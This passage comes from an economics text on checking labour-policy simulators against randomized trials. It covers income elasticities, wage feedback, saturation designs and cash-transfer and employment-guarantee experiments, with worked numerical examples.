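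To see what difference this makes, take the flat middle of a credit, where everybody receives the same amount and an extra dollar of earnings doesn't change it. The only response in this invented example is the income effect. Let $K$ be the size of the credit in thousands of dollars. The government values the first dollar paid to a low earner at $1.20, and the value falls by 5 cents for each further $1,000:

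$$v(K)=1.20-0.05K.$$

If almost all of a household's income comes from work, and the people who stop working had average earnings, an elasticity of −0.18 means that each extra dollar of credit lowers earnings by about 18 cents. (The measured falls of 16 cents for individuals and 29 cents for households suggest that this is a reasonable approximation.) Suppose the government would have collected 40 percent of those earnings through taxes and lower benefits. The full cost of an extra dollar of credit is then

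$$c=1-0.4\,\eta,$$

which comes to $1.072 when $\eta=-0.18$. The government should raise the credit until the value of the next dollar equals its cost. This gives

$$K^*=\frac{1.20-c}{0.05}.$$

| Income elasticity | Where the value comes from | Cost of an extra dollar | Best credit | Gain per recipient a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A model with no income effect | $1.000 | $4,000 | $400 |
| −0.05 | The simulator | $1.020 | $3,600 | $324 |
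| −0.11 | Landry's average | $1.044 | $3,120 | $243 |
| −0.18 | OpenResearch | $1.072 | $2,560 | $164 |
| −0.33 | Lower end of the OpenResearch range | $1.132 | $1,360 | $46 |

Replacing the simulator's assumption with the trial result lowers the best credit by nearly 30 percent, even though it raises the cost of an extra dollar by only 5 cents. The best credit is the one at which the value of one more dollar equals its cost, so a small change in that cost can change the best credit a lot.

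The mistake loses little money through the choice of credit size. If the true elasticity is −0.18 and the government adopts the simulator's credit of $3,600, it gains $137 per recipient, only $27 less than the $164 it would gain from the best possible credit. But the simulator's predicted gain was $324, more than twice as much as the government would get. A trial that corrects the elasticity may therefore help the government more in deciding whether the policy is worthwhile than in choosing the exact size of the credit.

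These figures depend on the invented values, and a different tax rate would change them. The German trial provides a partial check because Bernhard and colleagues estimated the lost revenue directly. They put it at about €94 a month for each recipient, or roughly 7.5 percent of the payment, compared with 7.2 percent in the example. Their estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range that runs from a small gain in revenue to a loss of about 19 percent of the payment. The loss came from people earning less, although the number with jobs hardly changed. A team that calibrated only the employment response to the German trial would therefore have concluded that the program cost the government almost nothing beyond the payment itself.

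Simulating an earnings credit requires a second elasticity, for the response to the withdrawal rate, and there is less evidence for it. A team can use the OpenResearch result to correct the simulator's income effect but not its substitution effect. If the team adjusts both to match a single employment figure, many combinations will fit equally well but lead to different credit schedules.

### Why two trials disagree

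The same research organization tested the same bonus at both Paycheck Plus sites, but only New York showed a gain in employment. The simplest explanation is chance. The difference between the two sites' effects has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so estimates nearly 4 points apart would be compatible with the same true effect in both cities.

Another possibility is that fewer people in Atlanta knew about the bonus or managed to claim it. MDRC's *An Earned Income Tax Credit That Works for Singles* reports that about 45 percent of eligible people in the Atlanta treated group received a bonus, while a majority of those eligible in New York received one each year. A credit can't draw people into work if they haven't heard of it. Suppose it raises employment by 4 percentage points, but only among people who understand it. If 65 percent understand it in one city and 45 percent in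 another, the measured effects will be 2.6 and 1.8 points. Although people in both cities respond to money in the same way, a simulator that assumes everyone understands the credit would need a different elasticity for each city.

The effects on work can also depend on local conditions. In the OpenResearch trial, they were substantially larger in Texas than in Illinois, although both states used the same payments, surveys and recruitment methods. Vivalt and colleagues suggest several reasons. Living costs were lower in Texas, so the money went further. Texas also had a less generous safety net, and faster job growth may have made people more confident that they could leave a job and find another later. Its minimum wage was lower too, but the researchers doubt that this explains much because the payments didn't change the wages people would accept. They had not planned the comparison, and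 with only two states they can't tell which explanation is right.

People also differ within each state. Vivalt and colleagues found larger falls in income among participants without children, and larger falls in work among those in their twenties. These results are exploratory, but they are a reason for care in applying an average to another population. Germany's trial excluded people with dependent children, while 74 percent of participants in the average American pilot had children, so the averages would differ even if the elasticity for each type of person were the same everywhere.

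A simulator calibrated to one trial includes the effects of all these local conditions in its estimate of how people respond to money. It will then reproduce that trial well but may fail in the next city. Before applying it elsewhere, a team with results from two sites can fit the model to one and forecast the other's results, entering the second site's wages, benefits, population and claiming rates. For Paycheck Plus, the model would be fitted to New York and tested on Atlanta. An accurate forecast would be weak evidence for the model, because anyone who simply predicted a small effect would probably have been close enough. A clear failure would show that the model was missing something important, though two sites are too few to identify what.

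A team with no second site to test against should at least run the optimizer with a range of elasticities from different trials. The elasticities in Corinth and Mayhew's four large pilots range from −0.41 in Compton to 0.02 in Chelsea. Some of that spread is noise, but a team with only one of these trials could have gotten any of the four estimates. In the example above, the best credit would be about $700 with Compton's elasticity and $4,200 with Chelsea's. A credit of $2,500 would lose $66 per recipient with Compton's elasticity and gain $364 with Chelsea's, so the government's decision would depend on which city its own population resembled more.

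## Wage, price and tax effects that a small trial leaves out

A team can use trial results to correct the elasticities in its simulator, but those results describe people whose wages and taxes stayed the same. A national policy can change both. If a credit draws many people into work, employers may be able to pay lower wages, and taxpayers have to cover the credit's cost. Economists have studied these effects mostly with models. In some models, a policy that works well on a small scale does harm once everyone is eligible.

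### A credit in a single labour market

Suppose that everyone in a labour market can claim a credit. Let $s$ be the credit as a percentage of the wage, $\hat w$ the percentage change in the wage that employers pay, and $\hat L$ the percentage change in employment. The supply elasticity $e_S$ is the percentage increase in the number of people who want to work when pay, including the credit, rises by 1 percent. The demand elasticity $e_D$ is the percentage increase in the number of workers whom employers want when the wage falls by 1 percent. For small changes,

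$$\hat L=e_S(s+\hat w)\ \text{ for workers},\qquad \hat L=-e_D\,\hat w\ \text{ for employers}.$$

A small trial leaves the wage unchanged, so $\hat w=0$ and the trial measures $e_S s$. When everyone gets the credit, the wage has to fall until employers want all the extra workers. Setting the two expressions equal gives

$$\hat w=-\frac{e_S}{e_S+e_D}\,s,\qquad \hat L=\frac{e_D}{e_S+e_D}\,e_S s.$$

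The national effect on employment is the trial's effect multiplied by $e_D/(e_S+e_D)$, which is less than 1.

Suppose Rule B is worth 10 percent of the wage, and a trial finds that it raises employment from 60 to 64 percent of adults. That is an increase of 6.7 percent, so $e_S$ is about 0.67. The trial provides no information about $e_D$, and the national effect depends heavily on it:

| Demand elasticity | Change in the wage | National employment rate | Employers' share of the credit |
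|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5.7% | 61.7% | 57% |
| 1 | −4.0% | 62.4% | 40% |
| 3 | −1.8% | 63.3% | 18% |
| Very large | None | 64.0% | None |

Enrolling more people in the same market wouldn't fix this. If half the workers can claim the credit and the demand elasticity is 1, the wage falls by 2 percent for everyone. Employment rises by 3.2 points among people who can claim and falls by 0.8 points among the rest. The difference between the two groups is still 4 points, as in the small trial, but employment in the whole market rises by only 1.2 points.

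A minimum wage can widen the gap further. If the wage can't fall, employers in this model have no reason to hire more people. The credit then affects who gets the jobs but not how many jobs there are, and a small trial would still show a gain of 4 points.

In Rule B's simulator, $250 of the $600 gain comes from market feedback, whereas feedback in this simple model reduces what workers gain. A positive figure is possible. *Equilibrium Policy Experiments and the Evaluation of Social Programs* (Lise, Seitz and Smith, 2005) cites a model of Swedish adult education in which the effects were 1.5 to 2 times as large once the labour market had adjusted. But the team should find out what produces the $250, because the trial won't test it.

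In simulation, a tuition subsidy raises enrolment far less when offered nationally than in a small trial, because offering it to everyone lowers graduates' extra pay. Heckman, Lochner and Taber simulated a $500 subsidy funded by a proportional tax in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (1998). Enrolment rose by 5.3 percent when they held wages fixed and by 0.46 percent when they let wages adjust. The formula above would produce a gap that wide only if the supply elasticity were about ten times the demand elasticity. That ratio is less surprising given that $500 is little compared with a lifetime of graduate pay, so a slight fall in that pay can cancel most of the incentive.

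The result depends on students expecting graduates' pay to fall. If they expect it to stay the same, enrolment at first rises nearly as much as in the fixed-wage simulation. People who never go to college pay more tax, but their own wages rise as less educated workers become scarcer. In a simulation of a $5,000 subsidy, they roughly broke even. Researchers couldn't use them as a control group for the national policy, because the policy changes their wages too.

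### Who gains and who pays

When the wage falls, part of the credit goes to employers. With a demand elasticity of 1, someone who used to earn $100 now gets $96 from the employer and about $10 from the government. The worker is about $6 better off and the employer saves $4. In simulations published in 2010, the economist Jesse Rothstein also found that employers captured part of the US earned income tax credit by paying lower wages.

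Workers who compete for the same jobs but can't claim the credit are left worse off. Lise and colleagues cite a study of an American bonus for unemployed people who found work quickly, which estimated that job losses among ineligible workers would offset 30 to 60 percent of the gain in employment. A trial that follows only the people who enrolled would not measure those losses.

A basic income instead pushes wages up, because some people work less and employers may have to pay more. The higher wage then draws some workers back. If 60 percent of the trial effect survived at national scale, as in the example with a demand elasticity of 1, the 3.9-point fall in employment in the OpenResearch trial would shrink to about 2.3 points. Bernhard and colleagues similarly conclude that a basic income benefits recipients rather than their employers, unlike what one might expect from a subsidy for low-paid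 work. But their trial paid 107 people in a country of over 80 million, and they caution that the effects of a large programme are harder to predict.

Those calculations leave out taxes. Private donors paid for the German trial, so nobody's taxes rose to fund it. A national programme with the same payments would cost €14.4 billion a year for every million recipients.

A team can subtract that cost from the welfare gain, but taxes also change behaviour. Lise and colleagues assume that each dollar of tax costs society $1.50, because people work or produce less when the government taxes them more. If Rule B needed $500 of new taxes per adult, the extra 50 cents on each dollar would come to $250, more than the $200 gain from direct response. A trial of Rule B would provide little evidence about this loss, because it enrols people who would receive the credit, and many of the people who would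 pay for it earn too much to qualify.

### The Self-Sufficiency Project

Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project gave economists an unusually good chance to test a model before using it to forecast the effects of a national policy. Between November 1992 and March 1995, the project enrolled about 6,000 single parents in parts of British Columbia and New Brunswick who had been on welfare for at least 11 of the previous 12 months. A randomly chosen half could receive an earnings supplement if they left welfare within a year for a job of at least 30 hours a week.

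The supplement lasted up to three years. It paid half the difference between a person's earnings and a benchmark, which was $37,000 a year in British Columbia and $30,000 in New Brunswick. A parent in British Columbia who earned $12,000 a year received another $12,500.

Lise and colleagues used a standard job-search model in which people without work choose how hard to look for it, and each additional bit of effort is harder than the last. Employers create jobs as long as they expect to profit from them. When a job seeker and an employer meet, they split the gains evenly, except that the wage can't go below the legal minimum.

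In a held-out test, researchers fitted the model to the control group and other Canadian data, then simulated the trial with wages and job creation fixed. They also simulated a second experiment, which tested whether the offer of a supplement would keep people on welfare longer. That experiment covered 3,315 single parents in Vancouver who had just gone on welfare. A random half learned that they could qualify for the supplement if they were still on welfare a year later.

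| Outcome in British Columbia | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the share who had not left welfare for work after 12 months | 17.3 points | 17.8 points |
| The same after 35 months | 11.8 points | 12.3 points |
| Rise in the share of new recipients who stayed on welfare for a year | 4.3 points | 3.9 points |

The last forecast is especially impressive because the second experiment gave people a reason to delay leaving welfare, while the first gave them a reason to hurry. But the measured effect has a standard error of 1.4 points, so forecasts of 2 or 6 points would also have fit it.

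Lise, Seitz and Smith (2006), in *Evaluating Search and Matching Models Using Experimental Data*, report that the model predicted far more moves from welfare to work in New Brunswick than the supplement produced. They infer that the cost of job search must rise much faster with effort in New Brunswick, but they reached this explanation only after the forecast had failed. They then used British Columbia for the national simulation, partly because the model had worked there. That choice was sensible for studying British Columbia, but a government considering the policy for the whole country should give the failure in New Brunswick as much weight as the success in British Columbia.

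### The same programme for everyone

Next, Lise and colleagues made the supplement available to everyone in British Columbia who had been on welfare for a year, with or without children. They calculated costs and benefits in two ways. One assumes that each recipient who finds work fills a new job and that nobody else's wages or behaviour change. The other lets the whole labour market adjust. The figures cover five years and a labour force of 1,000 low-skilled workers, in 1992 Canadian dollars.

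| | Rest of the market fixed | Whole market adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output | +$2,384,000 | −$884,000 |
| Cost of running the programme, including the cost of raising taxes | −$128,000 | −$154,000 |
| Cost of raising taxes for the extra payments | −$493,000 | −$944,000 |
| Net result | +$1,762,000 | −$1,982,000 |

Output accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the difference, and the cost of taxation matters less. Even if raising taxes did no harm, the programme would lose $987,000 when the whole market adjusts.

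Output falls because there are fewer jobs. In the simple model above, a subsidy lets employers pay less, and they respond by hiring more. Here the minimum wage gets in the way. Supplement recipients would accept very low pay, but their average pay over the first six months falls only from $938 to $894 a month. That is almost exactly the minimum wage, which was $5.50 an hour, for a 37.5-hour week. (With the supplement, they receive $1,989.)

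Other job seekers can bargain for higher pay because they have less to lose by going on welfare now that it can lead to a supplement. Workers who find a job in their last month of unemployment insurance start at 13 percent higher pay than they otherwise would. Employers therefore earn less from the average hire and create fewer jobs.

The supplement also changes how hard people look for work. Those on unemployment insurance search less as their benefits run out, and more of them end up on welfare. New welfare recipients have a reason to stay for a year. The average welfare spell still gets a month shorter, but so many more people go on welfare that recipients rise from 4.05 to 4.36 percent of the labour force. The employment rate falls from 90.15 to 89.72 percent. This drop would be hard to spot in national statistics, but the net loss is about $400 per worker a year.

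Nobody has tested this second set of results. Canada never adopted the supplement as a general policy, and Lise and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments could check the model only with wages and job creation fixed. The model matched the trial's earnings for people who found work, but not the differences between the treated and control groups in hourly wages and hours. That mismatch is a warning sign because the national result depends heavily on how the model sets wages.

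Lise and colleagues varied two assumptions, about how patient workers are and how quickly search costs rise. The net loss stayed between $1.86 million and $2.29 million. A higher minimum wage led to the same general conclusion. But none of these checks changes how wages respond to bargaining or how employers decide to create jobs, and the reversal comes from those parts of the model. The size of the loss is therefore very uncertain. The exercise does show that a model can forecast two experiments well and still support opposite decisions, depending on assumptions that neither experiment tested.

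The same assumptions affect which version of the policy looks best. Lise and colleagues simulated three alternatives:

| Version | Net result, rest of the market fixed | Net result, whole market adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +$1.76 million | −$1.98 million |
| Supplement cut by 75 percent | +$2.07 million | −$0.92 million |
| Payments for one year instead of three | +$1.51 million | −$1.47 million |
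| Two years on welfare to qualify instead of one | +$1.15 million | −$0.97 million |

An optimizer that kept the rest of the market fixed would rank the original second and the longer qualifying period last. When the whole market adjusts, the longer qualifying period is almost tied for first and the original comes last. Offering no supplement would then be the best choice, but an optimizer can find it only if the team includes it among the options.

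### Two simulators of basic income

Simulations of basic income disagree even more. Daruich and Fernández (2022), in *Universal Basic Income*, simulate giving every American adult $8,000 a year in 2000 dollars, or about $1,000 a month in 2020 dollars. Existing benefits continue, and higher taxes on wages fund the programme. People who are adults when it starts lose the equivalent of 6.0 percent of their consumption, while those born into the economy that eventually results lose 22.3 percent.

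*The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs* (Luduvice 2024) studies replacing food stamps, the earned income tax credit and other means-tested income support with a payment of $1,000 a month to each household. The government pays for it by raising the consumption tax from 4.3 to 23.6 percent. Output falls by about 8 percent, but people born into the new economy gain 3.9 percent. In a smaller reform that keeps total spending on transfers the same, they gain 2.8 percent.

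Daruich and Fernández also show how their result changes as a payment to a few people turns into a national policy:

| Who receives and who pays | Welfare of current adults | Welfare of later generations | Parents' investment in children's skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generation receives, and nobody pays | +27.3% | +8.4% | +6.7% |
| One generation receives and pays through its own taxes | −4.0% | −5.7% | −3.2% |
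| Everyone receives and pays, with wages and interest rates fixed | −7.4% | −28.6% | −14.2% |
| Everyone receives and pays, and wages and interest rates adjust | −6.0% | −22.3% | −11.5% |

(In the first two rows, "current adults" means the generation that receives the payments, and "later generations" means their children.)

The first row resembles a pilot, except that the payments last for life. The second row differs only in who pays, and the large gain becomes a loss. It somewhat overstates the burden, because a single generation has to cover the whole cost in every period of its life. The losses then grow as saving falls across the economy, because the government collects less tax on capital and has to tax wages more. Changes in wages and interest rates, which economists usually worry about, make the final result slightly better.

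The result in the last column is a particular problem for pilots meant to measure effects on children. Families invest more in their children's skills when they get free money, but less when they also pay the taxes that fund it. A pilot could therefore give the wrong direction for the national effect, even if it followed children for decades and measured the effect of the cash perfectly.

Daruich and Fernández tested their model against evidence about individual responses. American lottery winners, for instance, earn about $2.34 less a year for every $100 they win, compared with $1.92 to $2.20 in the model. This agreement supports the first row of the table but, as with the Canadian model, supports the last row much less strongly.

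### Which assumptions a pilot could test

The choice of tax explains much of the disagreement. When Daruich and Fernández fund their basic income with a consumption tax instead of a wage tax, every generation gains on average. They attribute the gain to the change in taxes, not to the payments. *A quantitative evaluation of universal basic income*, by Li, Conesa and Li (2023), also finds smaller efficiency losses with consumption taxes, but a huge majority of the households alive at the start lose under every reform in the paper. A government can choose the tax, so this part of the disagreement isn't really about how people behave. To judge the basic income itself, a team should compare the full reform with the same shift from wage to consumption taxes without the payments.

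Several other assumptions also matter. The losses in the table come from Daruich and Fernández's model and the gains from Luduvice's. Both apply to people born into the new economy.

| Change in the assumptions | Effect on the result | What a pilot could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hours respond less to pay (an elasticity of 1/3 instead of 1/2) | Loss falls from 22.3% to 11.7% | The response, if the pilot changes what people keep of their pay |
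| Parents' investment no longer affects children's skills | Loss falls from 22.3% to 12.6% | How parents use extra cash, but not how they react to higher taxes |
| The country's capital stock and interest rate stay fixed | Loss falls from 22.3% to 4.2% | Participants' own saving |
| Going to work has no fixed costs, such as commuting | The smaller reform's 2.8% gain becomes a 1.0% loss | Whether people take jobs when they no longer lose benefits by working |
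| Public spending and debt stay fixed instead of moving with output | The larger reform's gain falls from 3.9% to 0.4% | Nothing |

The response of hours to pay is the most useful thing for a trial to measure. It may explain much of the change between versions of the same study. Daruich and Fernández (2020), an earlier version that used the lower elasticity, put the long-run loss at no more than 9 percent. An ordinary basic income pilot would not measure this response because it captures only the income effect. A team would need to vary tax rates or wage subsidies among participants to estimate the elasticity in the table.

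A pilot could also test, at least in part, Luduvice's assumption about the costs of going to work. It would have to replace participants' existing benefits, as Finland's trial partly did, because the simulated gain comes from removing rules that cut benefits when people earn more. Most American pilots instead added cash to existing benefits. Such a test is needed because the result changed sign between versions of the paper. Luduvice (2021) found that the smaller reform caused a welfare loss once the transition was included, while the 2024 version finds a gain of 2.0 percent.

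No experiment on households can test the assumption about public spending and debt. In Luduvice's main simulations, both stay at a constant share of output. The larger reform shrinks the economy, so the government also spends less on everything else. If spending and debt stay at fixed levels instead, the larger reform gains 0.4 percent, while the smaller one, which makes the economy grow, gains 7.8 percent. An optimizer would pick the larger reform under the first assumption and the smaller one under the second, even though the simulated people have the same preferences in both cases.

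## Trials large enough to move a market

Some trials, which cost far more than ordinary ones, are large enough relative to the local economy to change wages and prices. These market effects undid most of a policy's benefit in France but added to the benefits of policies in Kenya and India.

### Treating different shares of different towns

In a saturation design, researchers randomize twice. They first randomly assign each town or labour market a saturation, the share of eligible people there who will get the policy. They then randomly select that share of eligible people in each place.

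Suppose a team tests Rule B this way, and the demand elasticity is 1, as in one of the cases in the previous section. The same wage-adjustment formula gives these employment rates:

| Share of the town with the credit | People with the credit | People without it | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| 50% | 63.2% | 59.2% | 61.2% |
| 75% | 62.8% | 58.8% | 61.8% |
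| 100% | 62.4% | – | 62.4% |

Within every mixed town, the gap is still 4 points. The team can see the loss to people without the credit and the smaller total gain only by comparing towns. If it also records wages, it can estimate the demand elasticity and put that number into its simulator. Here, wages are 4 percent lower and employment is 4 percent higher in a fully treated town than in an untreated one, so the elasticity is 1.

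*Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crepon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of this kind in 235 French labour markets, with the same five saturations as in the table. Private agencies gave intensive job-search help to young graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. After eight months, graduates assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job than those not assigned. J-PAL, a research network that runs and summarizes randomized trials, puts the gain at 2.5 percentage points, although only 35 percent of those assigned enrolled.

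Crepon and colleagues found that the gains came partly at the expense of eligible jobseekers who didn't get the help, especially where jobs were scarce. The gains also faded within a year. Overall, the programme seems to have had very little net benefit. A trial in a single city would probably have measured only the gains and been reported as a modest success.

Rule B could have the same problem, since it would also send more people to compete for jobs. The French result doesn't show how large the displacement would be under Rule B. Employers may need more than eight months to create jobs for extra applicants, in which case displacement would shrink with time. But the trial treated only eligible graduates, even in towns with 100 percent saturation. These graduates may have taken some of their jobs from older or less educated workers, who were outside the trial.

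### The cost in sample size

People in the same town share employers, so their outcomes tend to move together. When a whole town gets the policy, each extra participant from that town therefore adds less information than a participant from somewhere new. If an individually randomized trial needs $n$ people per arm, a trial that assigns whole areas and measures $m$ people in each needs about

$$n\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

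Here $\rho$ is the intracluster correlation, the share of the outcome's variation that lies between areas. Rule B needed 2,350 people per arm to detect a gain of 4 points. With 50 people per area and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so it needs about 8,100 per arm.

| People measured per area | People per arm | Areas per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,400 | 341 |
| 50 | 8,100 | 162 |
| 500 | 61,000 | 122 |

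Measuring more people in each area soon stops helping. Even with unlimited interviews in each area, the team would need about 118 areas per arm. Wager and Xu give the extreme example of a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries. If it randomizes by country, its effective sample size can't exceed 100.

Good records of past employment reduce the number of people a trial needs. A correlation of 0.05 means that an area's employment rate typically differs from the average by about 11 percentage points, and much of that difference will have existed for years. If adjusting for past employment lowers the correlation to 0.01, the team needs only 3,500 people per arm, in 70 areas.

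Here too, testing the simulator's forecast takes a larger sample. If the simulator forecasts a gain of 4 points for a fully treated town and the true gain is 2.4, the trial has to detect a gap of 1.6 points. With 50 people per area and a correlation of 0.01 between outcomes within an area, it needs about 440 areas per arm. The French trial had 235 areas in total. A saturation trial can therefore detect that a simulator is badly wrong about market feedback, but it will often miss a 1.6-point error.

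The team also has to choose which saturations to test. Towns at 0 and 100 percent give the most precise estimate of the total effect. Towns in between show who loses when others get the credit, but using them leaves fewer towns for the main comparison. If the team mostly wants to know whether to adopt Rule B, it should put most towns at the two extremes.

### Cash for villages in Kenya

The size of an area also matters, because money and workers cross boundaries. A large cash-transfer experiment in western Kenya shows how much a trial can miss if its areas are too small.

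For *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), Egger, Haushofer and colleagues worked with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to poor households. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded the charity and chairs its board. GiveDirectly paid about $1,000 each to over 10,500 households in a study area of 653 villages. It paid in three instalments over eight months, and recipients knew that there would be no more. The total typically equalled 75 percent of a recipient household's annual spending. In treated villages, the money came to over 15 percent of local GDP during the peak year.

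The researchers randomized twice here too, but with villages instead of people. They randomly assigned groups of neighbouring villages to high or low saturation, then randomly chose two thirds of the villages in the high-saturation groups and one third in the low-saturation groups for treatment. In treated villages, the money went to every household with a thatched roof, about a third of all households.

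The average household lived within two kilometres of seven other villages, so a control village could easily be next to a treated one. To allow for this, Egger and colleagues estimated how outcomes varied with the amount of cash that arrived in and near each village. The table shows their results alongside those from a simple comparison of treated and control villages. The figures are annual and in dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices. The payment was worth $1,871 on the same basis.

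| Outcome | Simple comparison | Full effect on recipients, or on firms in treated villages | Full effect on non-recipients, or on firms in control villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending | +$294 | +$339 | +$335 |
| Household wage earnings | +$42 | +$74 | +$183 |
| Firms' revenue, per household | −$30 | +$322 | +$237 |

In the last row, local firms' revenue rose by about 65 percent in treated villages and 48 percent in control villages. Revenue rose in the control villages because cash recipients spent money there too. This left revenue about the same in both groups, so a simple comparison would wrongly suggest that the cash did nothing for local firms.

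Households that received nothing also spent about 13 percent more, roughly the same increase as recipients. They hadn't drawn down their savings, and recipients had given them very little. Most of their extra income came from wages. Recipients showed no sign of working less.

Egger and colleagues summarize all this in a multiplier, the total rise in local GDP divided by the amount of cash. With $T$ for the cash and $\Delta\text{GDP}_t$ for the rise at time $t$, it is

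$$M=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^{\bar t}\Delta\text{GDP}_t\,dt.$$

Estimates of $M$ over 29 months are 2.58 from spending and 2.47 from incomes, so each dollar of cash raised local output by about $2.50.

That number is much less certain than the gains to non-recipients. The average of the two estimates has a standard error of 1.39, so a rough 95 percent range is −0.2 to 5.2. The researchers had few interviews from the first months after the payments, when people probably spent the most. Leaving out the first nine months lowers the two estimates to 2.07 and 1.44.

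An earlier simulation of cash transfers in rural Kenya predicted a multiplier of 1.6 to 1.9. The trial's estimate is higher, but even a trial of this size was too imprecise to rule out the forecast. The trial did give strong evidence that people outside the programme gained.

Prices rose by only 0.1 percent on average, and by less than 1 percent even when the payments peaked. Egger and colleagues speculate that local firms had time to spare. The typical shop or workshop had one worker, its owner, and firms outside farming averaged 1.9 customers an hour. Owners could serve more people without hiring anyone or buying equipment.

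Feedback does not always shrink a policy's gain. In the Kenyan trial, it spread the gain to people whom an ordinary trial would have ignored or used as controls. But a government shouldn't expect a multiplier of 2.5 from Rule B. Donors outside the area paid for the Kenyan transfers, so no local household had to spend less to fund them. Taxpayers would pay for Rule B, and their lower spending would offset some or all of the boost. Firms in a richer economy may also have less idle capacity. If Rule B's simulated $250 of market feedback comes from extra spending, the team should check how the simulator models taxpayers' spending.

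### India's employment guarantee

The Indian evidence avoids one of these problems because the policy did not bring in outside money. India's employment guarantee scheme offers rural households paid public work. *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2023) studied a reform that made the scheme work better. Sub-districts got the reform in random order. According to an earlier version of the study, the trial covered 157 sub-districts of 60,000 people each, and the government spent no more on the scheme than before.

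The reform raised the earnings of beneficiary households by 14 percent and reduced poverty by 26 percent. About 2 of those 14 points came from the scheme itself, and the rest, 86 percent of the gain, came from other earnings, as private employers paid more and hired more people. A trial that improved the scheme for a few hundred scattered households would probably have missed most of the benefit.

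In a simple model of supply and demand, better public work draws people away from private employers, who have to raise wages and so hire fewer workers. In India, private wages and employment both rose. Muralidharan and colleagues think this happened mainly because employers had the power to hold wages down. Suppose one landowner employs most of a village. Hiring one more worker at a higher wage means paying everyone else more, so the landowner keeps both pay and hiring low. If the public scheme gives workers a better alternative, the landowner has to pay the higher wage anyway and no longer saves money by hiring fewer people.

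Consistent with this, workers held out for higher wages after the reform, and employment grew more in villages where fewer people owned the land. Local spending may also have helped, since businesses outside farming grew rapidly despite the higher wages.

A simulator that assumed competitive employers and left out the effects of extra spending would have predicted a fall in private employment. Adjusting its elasticities would not have fixed this, because the error lay in how it modelled employers. A large trial of a tax or benefit that affects a whole labour market may therefore be most valuable for showing the direction of the feedback.

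### Small random price changes

Researchers can also estimate market feedback without moving the market. They measure how people react to small price changes and then calculate what would happen if a policy changed the price for everyone.

Wager and Xu designed their method for a platform that pays suppliers, such as a ride-hailing company deciding how much to pay drivers. If it raises pay for everyone, more drivers go out, each of them gets fewer trips, and some of the incentive disappears. The method works as follows:

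1. The platform adds a small amount to the pay of a random half of the drivers and subtracts the same amount from the pay of the rest. The total number of drivers hardly changes.
2. It measures how much more often the better-paid drivers work. This gives $\Delta$, the response to an extra dollar when everyone else's pay stays the same.
3. It corrects $\Delta$ for competition between drivers.
4. It uses the corrected response to adjust everyone's pay slightly in the more profitable direction, and starts again.

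With $\mu$ for the share of drivers who are working and $p$ for their pay per trip, the corrected response is

$$\frac{d\mu}{dp}=\frac{\Delta}{1+\dfrac{p\,\Delta}{\mu}\,k},$$

where $k$ is the percentage by which each driver's trips fall when the number of drivers rises by 1 percent. Suppose pay is $20 a trip, 40 percent of drivers are working, an extra dollar raises a driver's chance of working by 1 percentage point, and $k$ is 0.8. The denominator is then 1.4, so paying everyone a dollar more raises participation by only 0.71 points. In a simulated market, Wager and Xu started with a payment of 30, and the method soon brought it down to about 17, close to the best value.

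The correction depends on knowing $k$. Wager and Xu assume that the platform knows how trips depend on the numbers of drivers and customers. This is plausible for a company that assigns the trips itself, but no government knows the equivalent of $k$ for jobs. Wager and Xu also assume that the market is large, that drivers can predict how busy they will be, and that drivers affect one another only through their total number.

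Munro and colleagues replace that knowledge with more measurement. They assume a large market in which prices balance supply and demand, and in which each person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment and on prices. Their trial randomizes the policy as usual, and separately shifts the price that each participant faces slightly up or down. Applied to Rule B, with a demand elasticity of 1 and figures per 100 adults, the calculation would go like this:

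1. The ordinary comparison shows that the credit brings 4 more people into work at the current wage. Employers don't yet want them, so there is a surplus of 4 workers.
2. The random wage shifts show that a 1 percent lower wage makes 0.4 fewer people want to work and makes employers want 0.6 more. It therefore removes 1 worker from the surplus.
3. The wage has to fall by 4 percent to remove the whole surplus.
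4. That fall reduces the number of people who want to work by 4 × 0.4 = 1.6.
5. The total effect is 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 more people in work, as in a fully treated town.

Varying only workers' pay would show how many people want to work at each wage, but not how many workers employers want to hire. To measure that, the team would also have to vary employers' costs at random, perhaps through small payroll subsidies and charges. An online platform can do this by changing its fees. It would be harder for a government, which would probably need new legislation and would face complaints from employers assigned the charge.

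The estimate of the indirect effect is also imprecise, because it comes from reactions to tiny price changes. Halving the error in an ordinary trial takes four times as many participants. For the indirect effect in the design of Munro and colleagues, it takes more than 16 times as many, because the price changes must shrink as the market grows.

Both methods estimate the effect of a small change in policy. In the Rule B example, that effect can be scaled up exactly to a larger change, because every response is a straight line. A minimum wage that stopped pay from falling would make the responses nonlinear. Arkhangelsky and Rutgers (2025), in *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets*, find the same limit in markets such as school admissions, where researchers know the exact rule that allocates places. Even there, researchers can identify only the effects of small reforms unless they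 make stronger assumptions.

They also suggest a good use for such estimates in testing simulators. A model of a large reform should be able to reproduce the measured effect of a small one. A team could run its simulator with slightly more people on the credit and compare the result with the trial's estimate of the same change. A mismatch would be a reason to distrust the simulator's national forecast, though a match would be little evidence that it can predict the effects of much larger changes.

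Munro and colleagues offer another way to use a trial when nobody can estimate the price responses. Suppose the team has given the credit to a random half of the eligible people in a labour market. It can then look for a better way to choose recipients, provided the new group shifts supply and demand by the same amount as the random half did. Wages should then stay where they were during the trial, so the trial's results apply directly. This condition excludes rules that would move the market further, some of which might be better, but it also makes the predicted gain depend less on untested market feedback.

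### Putting a measured wage change into the model

Researchers could measure a market response directly in the trial of PROGRESA, Mexico's school-payment programme, because the villages in it were isolated from one another. If children in a treated village left work for school, employers there might have to raise wages for the remaining child workers. Higher wages would make work more tempting and weaken the programme's effect.

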